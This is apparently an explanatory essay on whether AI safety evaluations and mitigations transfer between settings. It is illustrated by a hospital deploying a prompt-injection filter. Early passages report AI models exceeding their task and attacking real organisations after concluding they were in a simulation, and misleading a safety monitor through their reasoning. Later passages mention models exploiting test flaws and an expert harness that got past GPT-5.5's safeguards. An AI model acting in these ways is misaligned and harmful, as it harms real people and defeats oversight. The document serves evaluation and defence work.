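| Added a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already believed it was. It had assumed the company was part of the exercise. A clear statement of what was off limits would probably have prevented this attack, even with the internet connection open.

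Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When there were stronger signs that its surroundings were real, it was more likely to mention possible harm but acted almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't explain all of its behaviour.

A separate incident supports this. UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. The model still took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a simulation that recreated the situation, the model often attacked people even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026).

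### Does bad behaviour in a simulation count?

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't predicted any of this. None had included a cybersecurity exercise with some signs that it was simulated, others that it was real, and no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

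It is hard to tell from these rates how the models would behave in real use. The new exercise is itself a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was one. One could argue that a model does nothing wrong by attacking what it has correctly recognised as a simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault anyway. The July incidents are a good argument for this, because Mythos 5 also stated that it was in a simulation and was wrong. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training is in simulations. If a model attacks whenever it decides that its surroundings aren't real, people are safe only as long as it never mistakes a real system for a simulation.

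The mistake can also cause other mitigations to fail. One of Anthropic's monitors uses a language model to review an agent's actions and reasoning. When the monitor reviewed the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed, so one of the monitor's support factors is that the agent's reasoning isn't misleading.

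More realistic tests would help with evaluation awareness, but they can also be more dangerous. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest tests, and it resumed most of its evaluations only after tightening internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). However, a sealed environment differs from the real world in ways a model may notice. Simulated tool results can partly resolve this trade-off if they are realistic enough.

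### The harness decides what a result supports

Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's forecasts both went wrong partly because a harness or environment wasn't what people had assumed. But no single harness is right for every test. OpenAI's guidance for outside testers matches the harness to the claim that a test is meant to support:

| Claim | Suitable harness |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably build |
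| Model A does better than model B | The same setup, or set of setups, for both, chosen in advance |
| The safeguards hold against this kind of attacker | A setup that produces the strongest attack such a person could manage |

A test result that is useful for one purpose can be misleading for another. UK AISI found that letting agents process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A test with the lower limit could compare two models fairly, but anyone who treated the scores as the most either model could do would underestimate both.

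UK AISI's experts built a harness to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards. It stored a pattern of text that got around the safeguards and reapplied it at every step, including after they blocked an attempt. The pattern worked on every harmful cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. A test with only typed prompts would have supported a claim about casual misuse, but not about misuse by experts.

Scoring can mislead even with a suitable harness. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

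The company with the refund agent most needs to know how often the agent will misbehave in ordinary use, which none of the three claims quite covers. OpenAI's guidance explicitly leaves claims about a model's tendencies to further work. The error analysis by Williams and colleagues suggests that testers should use the deployment's own harness for this kind of claim, even if a different one would make the model more capable. The company could replay last month's emails through its actual software, simulating only the payment tool.

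Replaying last month's emails wouldn't show whether the agent can resist fraud, because they may contain no serious attempt at it. A test of fraud resistance should give the attacker the best tools a determined fraudster could build for writing and revising emails. The agent should still run in the company's own harness, since a fraudster can change the emails but not the software that reads them.

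## How to check a transfer before relying on it

Suppose a hospital has an agent that reads patients' records and sends messages to patients and other clinics. The hospital wants to protect the agent with Portcullis, a filter that a retailer already uses on its English chat service. The retailer sent the same 500 attacks to its chatbot with the filter off and then on, and the number that succeeded fell from 150 to 12. (The hospital, the retailer and their figures are invented.) The filter clearly worked for the retailer, but the hospital still has to find out whether the filter can play the same role in its own system and whether the filter's support factors are present there.

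### Describing the two settings

Both organisations would say that they want to stop "attacks" on an "AI assistant", which makes their situations sound more alike than they are. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends describing each setting in five fields:

| | Retailer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Portcullis and a chatbot | Portcullis and an agent that can read records and send messages |
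| Population of cases | Shoppers' messages in English | Messages, letters and records in English, Spanish and Bengali |
| Conditions | The filter screens one short message at a time | Some records run to hundreds of pages |
| Outcome | The chatbot gives a harmful answer | Private information reaches the wrong person |
| Period | Last spring, with that version of the filter | The coming year, with whatever version the vendor supplies |

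Companies do make claims that ignore such differences. Reynolds recounts how vendors of legal-research tools advertised the finished products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because one component, the set of databases the tools drew on, was trusted. When researchers later tested two of the tools, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

All five fields differ between the retailer and the hospital. Some of the differences may be harmless, but the hospital needs a reason to think so in each case.

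### Searching up and down for the role

Hardie and Cartwright use the term *vertical search* for moving between more concrete and more abstract descriptions of what a measure did. The nutrition project in Bangladesh needed a more abstract description than "educate the mother", but sometimes a more concrete one helps. CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021), a guide from an education think tank, suggests that California's officials should have replaced "smaller classes improve achievement" with something like "more time with good teachers helps children who are behind in reading". The Tennessee trial didn't establish this narrower claim, but it would have prompted officials to count the good teachers. California hired 12,000 extra teachers in the first year, many of whom hadn't finished their training.

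For Portcullis, the hospital could consider these descriptions, from concrete to abstract:

1. It blocks shoppers' messages that ask for something harmful.
2. It recognises malicious instructions and stops them before the model acts on them.
3. It keeps private information from people who shouldn't have it.
4. It prevents harm.

The second description fits best because it is the most concrete one that could be true in both places. The first is too concrete, as it was for the refund agent. The third is what the hospital wants, but it covers honest mistakes, such as sending a test result to an old address, and the retailer tested only attacks. The fourth is too vague to suggest any support factors.

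A rival description, "it recognises the usual wording of English attacks", also fits the retailer's results. Reynolds, drawing on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, points out that the same observations can support several generalisations that differ only on cases nobody has examined. The hospital couldn't learn which description is right from another 500 attacks like the retailer's, but it might from a few with unfamiliar wording, such as a polite letter asking the clinic's assistant to copy a patient's full record to a new specialist.

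### Searching across and along the chain

*Horizontal search* means looking for everything else that had to be in place. These conditions can be hard to see from the original study. Bassey (2013), in *Book Review*, points out that only schools with spare rooms took part in the Tennessee trial, so a shortage of rooms could not have affected its results.

It helps to search one step at a time. For an attack on the hospital's agent, the steps are:

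1. The text containing the instruction reaches the filter.
2. The filter scores it above the threshold.
3. The harness stops the agent from sending anything.
4. A member of staff reviews the case and decides what to do.

In *Does this policy work here?*, a short guide from Durham University, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) advise people to think through how the cause produces its effect at each step, because this is a good clue to which support factors the step needs. Their example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. Higher prices might reduce sales because people don't want to pay them, or because they remind people of the government's health warnings. The first requires shoppers to mind the extra cost more than they enjoy the drink. The second requires them to connect the price with the tax, remember the warnings and care about their health.

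The guide also asks about support factors, *derailers* (which stop a step), *detractors* (which weaken it) and *safeguards* (which protect it from the other two). In the hospital's third step, the activity is holding back outgoing messages:

- A support factor is that every outgoing message passes through the same queue.
- A derailer would be an agent that finds its email blocked and sends the same text through the patient portal.
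- A detractor would be a slow filter that staff bypass for urgent messages.
- A safeguard would be a software rule that rejects any address the patient hasn't confirmed.

The absence of a necessary support factor is strong evidence against a step, but the presence of one is only weak evidence for it, since others may be missing. Some of the most useful checks are therefore very simple. Cartwright, Munro and Pemberton (2026), in *Causal Processes and Their Warrant*, suggest that a child protection agency with a new way of working should look in its case records for signs that staff actually use it. Similarly, the hospital can check that the filter's log has a verdict for every letter the agent has read.

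### Imagining that it has failed

In a *pre-mortem*, people assume that the plan has failed and try to explain why. Hardie and Cartwright recommend it because people are tempted not to ask for evidence when they suspect they won't like the answer. In *Making the Most of the Evidence in Education*, Cowen and Cartwright (2014) advise that everyone write down possible causes before the discussion, and that the person in charge of the plan read theirs out first so that others feel free to criticise the plan.

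Suppose the hospital's staff imagine that the agent has sent a patient's HIV result to a former partner, and try to explain how it happened. A receptionist suggests that the phone number was out of date, and a nurse suggests that the former partner still had the patient's password. Portcullis would probably miss both, because neither involves text that looks malicious. An engineer suggests that somebody hid an instruction in a scanned letter. The night manager points out that nobody reviews stopped messages after 8 p.m.

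In *Predicting What Will Happen When You Intervene*, a paper for social workers, Cartwright and Hardie describe three ways a promising plan can go wrong, which could prompt further ideas about how a transfer might fail. Something may interrupt the plan, as when the vendor changes the filter's threshold. Other causes may offset it, as when the hospital connects the agent to more records and creates more risk than the filter removes. Or the plan may defeat itself, as when staff trust the filter so much that they stop checking messages.

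### Evidenced, missing or unknown

The hospital can now list the support factors and mark what it knows about each:

| Support factor | Status | Cheapest test or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The filter screens patients' typed messages | Evidenced | The log has a verdict for each one |
| The filter screens letters and records | Missing | Engineers reroute them through the filter |
| The filter can read scanned letters | Unknown | Set it to flag a harmless code phrase, and scan a letter containing the phrase |
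| A flag stops messages on every channel | Unknown | Use the code phrase on each channel in a test copy |
| The filter catches attacks inside long records | Unknown | Try 20 known attacks alone, then inside invented records |
| The filter catches attacks in Spanish and Bengali | Unknown | Ask native speakers to write 20 in each language |
| False alarms are rare enough | Unknown | Run the filter on last month's messages without blocking any |
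| Staff review stopped messages promptly | Missing at night | Change the rota, or stop the agent from sending at night |

Cowen and Cartwright suggest checking such factors one at a time and stopping at the first one that is missing and can't be put in place. This can quickly rule a measure out, but it can't show that a measure will work unless the list of factors is complete, which is hard to be sure of.

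The hospital should start with the test that has the highest chance of ending the project per hour of work, because that order takes the least time on average. Suppose the code-phrase test takes 2 hours and has a 30% chance of ending the project, while the language test takes 40 hours and has a 50% chance. Starting with the code-phrase test takes 2 + (0.7 × 40) = 30 hours on average, and starting with the language test takes 40 + (0.5 × 2) = 41.

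If a factor is missing, the project can still go ahead if there is a substitute. Cartwright and Hardie give the example of a service that depends on talking to clients in English, where an interpreter can make up for a client's lack of English.

Suppose the hospital's tests give these results:

- The filter can't read scanned letters.
- Flags stop emails and texts but not portal messages, which engineers fix in a day.
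- The filter catches 18 of the 20 known attacks alone and 7 inside long records. When it screens each document in a record separately, it catches 16.
- It catches 17 of 20 attacks in Spanish and 6 of 20 in Bengali.
- It flags 900 of last month's 20,000 messages, mostly from patients asking about doses, overdoses or self-harm.

With only twenty attacks tested, the true catch rate in Bengali could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and even 54% is too low. The retailer had little chance to discover the false alarms, because shoppers rarely ask about overdoses. In a hospital, someone could die if such a message is blocked.

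### The decision

The hospital decides to use Portcullis on these conditions:

- The agent handles only typed text in English and Spanish. Staff deal with scanned letters and with messages in Bengali.
- The filter screens each document in a record separately.
- When the filter flags a patient's message, a nurse reads it straight away.
- The agent can send information only to contact details that the patient has recently confirmed, and the software enforces this.
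- The agent sends nothing at night.
- The approval lapses if the vendor changes the filter, or if the hospital changes the model or adds a tool, a language or a new source of documents.

The filter still misses about a fifth of the known attacks inside records, so the hospital relies mainly on the rule about contact details to keep information from strangers. That rule wouldn't stop a former partner who has the patient's password, so test results also need a second login check or a phone call.

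### The objection that there are no weights

This procedure doesn't explain how to combine the evidence, so two careful people could fill in the same table and reach different decisions.

Cartwright and colleagues use terms such as "weak" and "strong" because people often lack the information to assign probabilities. They also say, correctly, that a chain is no better supported than its weakest step. But this is only an upper limit, so someone who looks only at the weakest step could be much too confident. If each of five necessary steps has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If the steps are independent, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

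Adding up scores can be misleading. Cowen and Cartwright's guide includes a scorecard that gives a measure up to 10 points each for effect size, relevance, cost, side effects and support factors. A measure that scores 10 on everything except support factors, where it scores 1, would total 41 out of 50 but might not work at all. The scores are more useful for the guide's other purpose, finding out where colleagues disagree and why.

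A single probability can also hide the most serious doubts. Cartwright and Hardie point out that people may have misunderstood how a measure works or overlooked something that could stop it. Multiplying the probabilities of the listed factors doesn't account for factors missing from the list.

Where the hospital does have numbers, it should use them, with care about what they measure:

*Share of attacks that get past both = share the filter misses × share of those that staff miss*

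The attacks that get past the filter may be the polite, plausible ones, which staff also tend to trust. Suppose the filter misses 20% of attacks and staff miss 10% of attacks in general. If staff miss half of the attacks that get past the filter, 10% of all attacks get past both, not the 2% that comes from multiplying the two rates. Reynolds gives a similar example, in which two accurate studies lead to a wrong prediction because reviewers are worse at catching the errors that the best systems make. To get the right number, the hospital has to test its staff on the attacks that the filter missed.

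### Declaring the assumptions

The hospital had to work out most of the filter's support factors itself, though the vendor could have listed some of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a duty of this kind for AI developers who use evaluations to argue that their models are safe. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, and outside experts would review the justifications. For tests of an existing model, the main assumptions are:

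1. The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
3. The testers got the model to show everything it can do.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is people misusing a model. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because it might find methods no human would think of. They want regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate, which for now could mean halting a great deal of it. Even someone who rejects that rule can accept their recommendation that developers still run evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, but not use the results to argue that a model is safe.

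A later paper, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), presents a template for reporting evaluations that includes their assumptions and the changes that would make a result out of date. It also scores 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025. Eighteen discussed their limitations, but only twelve discussed their assumptions, and none of those twelve got full marks for it. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) proposes a similar template for the assumptions that connect a test score to a claim about what a model can do.

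A list of assumptions is most useful if it explains what each one is for. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), a study of how practitioners handle assumptions, recommends writing them as premises of an argument, so that people can see what to examine. The hospital is more likely to check its patients' languages after reading "The filter will work for your users if they write in English" than after reading "We tested in English."

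The vendor can't supply the whole list, because only the hospital can find out who reads the alerts at night. The hospital, though, has to learn from the vendor which attacks Portcullis was trained on. Reynolds divides the work between developers, who know how they built and tested a system, and the organisations that use it, which know their own cases and staff.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines the assumptions and evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators first formally required safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

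The standard definition of a safety case requires an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The retailer's safety case therefore doesn't cover the hospital, even if every statement in it is true. The hospital could reuse the evidence about how the filter works, but would need new arguments for everything that depends on its records, patients and staff.

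*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence. It acknowledges that the risks of an AI system can change with fine-tuning, the harness and the deployment, whereas traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. Templates can save work and remind people of questions they might forget. But they also make it easy to reuse the retailer's argument without checking whether it holds for the new deployment.

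Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI risk becoming this because they concentrate on the moment of release. Engineering decisions throughout development make aircraft safe to fly, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For the hospital, restricting where the agent can send messages is one such decision, and it protects patients even when the filter misses an attack.

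### Why not just test it here?

For some questions, the hospital can test the filter on its own agent instead of relying on the retailer's result. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because direct evidence from the target makes the original result unnecessary. Once the hospital has run the filter on last month's messages, for example, it no longer needs the retailer's false positive rate.

But a local test is also a study setting that differs from ordinary use. The people who write test attacks, for example, may not think like real attackers. The hospital also has to choose what to test. If it tried only short typed messages in English, it would be repeating the retailer's test. It tested scanned letters and long records because the searches had identified them as possible problems.

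Local tests also miss rare harms. Suppose the agent sends 20,000 messages in a month-long trial and none reaches the wrong person. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, or 36 wrong messages a year. To show that the rate is below one a year, the hospital would need about 720,000 messages without an error, which would take three years.

A test can itself do damage if the test copy of the agent is still connected to the real mail server, because it could send invented cancer results to real patients. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached real companies because of a similar mistake. Before running the test, the hospital should confirm that nothing can leave the test system. It can do this by sending a harmless message from that system to one of the hospital's own addresses and checking that it doesn't arrive.

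Local testing is enough when the harm is common enough to appear in the test, staff would notice it quickly and could correct it, the test cases come from ordinary use, and nobody is trying to get around the mitigation. False alarms about appointment reminders meet all these conditions. Theft of medical records fails most of them, so the hospital also needs evidence from elsewhere, an understanding of how the filter works, and a limit on what the agent can do.

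### Releasing it in stages

A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The hospital could start by having the agent write drafts that nobody sends. Staff could then approve each message, and later the agent could send appointment reminders for one clinic without approval. If that goes well, the hospital could add other clinics and other kinds of message.

Starting small helps most when a fault takes time to notice. If the delay begins with the first faulty message, then:

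*Expected faulty messages = 1 + (fault rate × messages per day × days until someone notices)*

Suppose 1 message in 200 is faulty and staff take a week after the first faulty message to notice. If the agent sends 650 messages a day across the whole hospital, about 24 patients get a faulty message. If it sends 20 a day for one clinic, fewer than two do. If staff notice within a day, the hospital-wide figure falls to about four. But neither starting small nor monitoring closely prevents the first faulty message, so they are poor protection against a harm that must never happen.

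Each stage is also a new setting. While staff approve every message, their attention is one of the support factors, and it disappears once the agent sends messages by itself, so success at the second stage is only limited evidence about the third. Attackers may also ignore the agent until many patients use it, so a month without incidents at one clinic doesn't show that the filter can stop them.

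The hospital should check whether the filter is working before any harm occurs. Cowen and Cartwright recommend measuring intermediate outcomes, as when a teacher checks what pupils remember at the end of a lesson instead of waiting for the exam. The hospital could track how many documents have a verdict and how long flagged messages wait for a nurse. It could also plant a letter containing the code phrase once a week. If the filter misses the letter, something has broken, even if nobody has attacked the agent yet.

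Some problems appear only at full scale. At the rate in the hospital's test, one clinic would produce about one flag a day and the whole hospital about 30. Nurses may read flags carefully when they get one a day but skim them when they get 30. Before the last stage, the hospital can give the nurses a week of 30 flags a day, include a few known attacks, and count how many of those attacks they catch. It should also decide beforehand who can switch the agent off and who will handle 650 messages a day while it is off.
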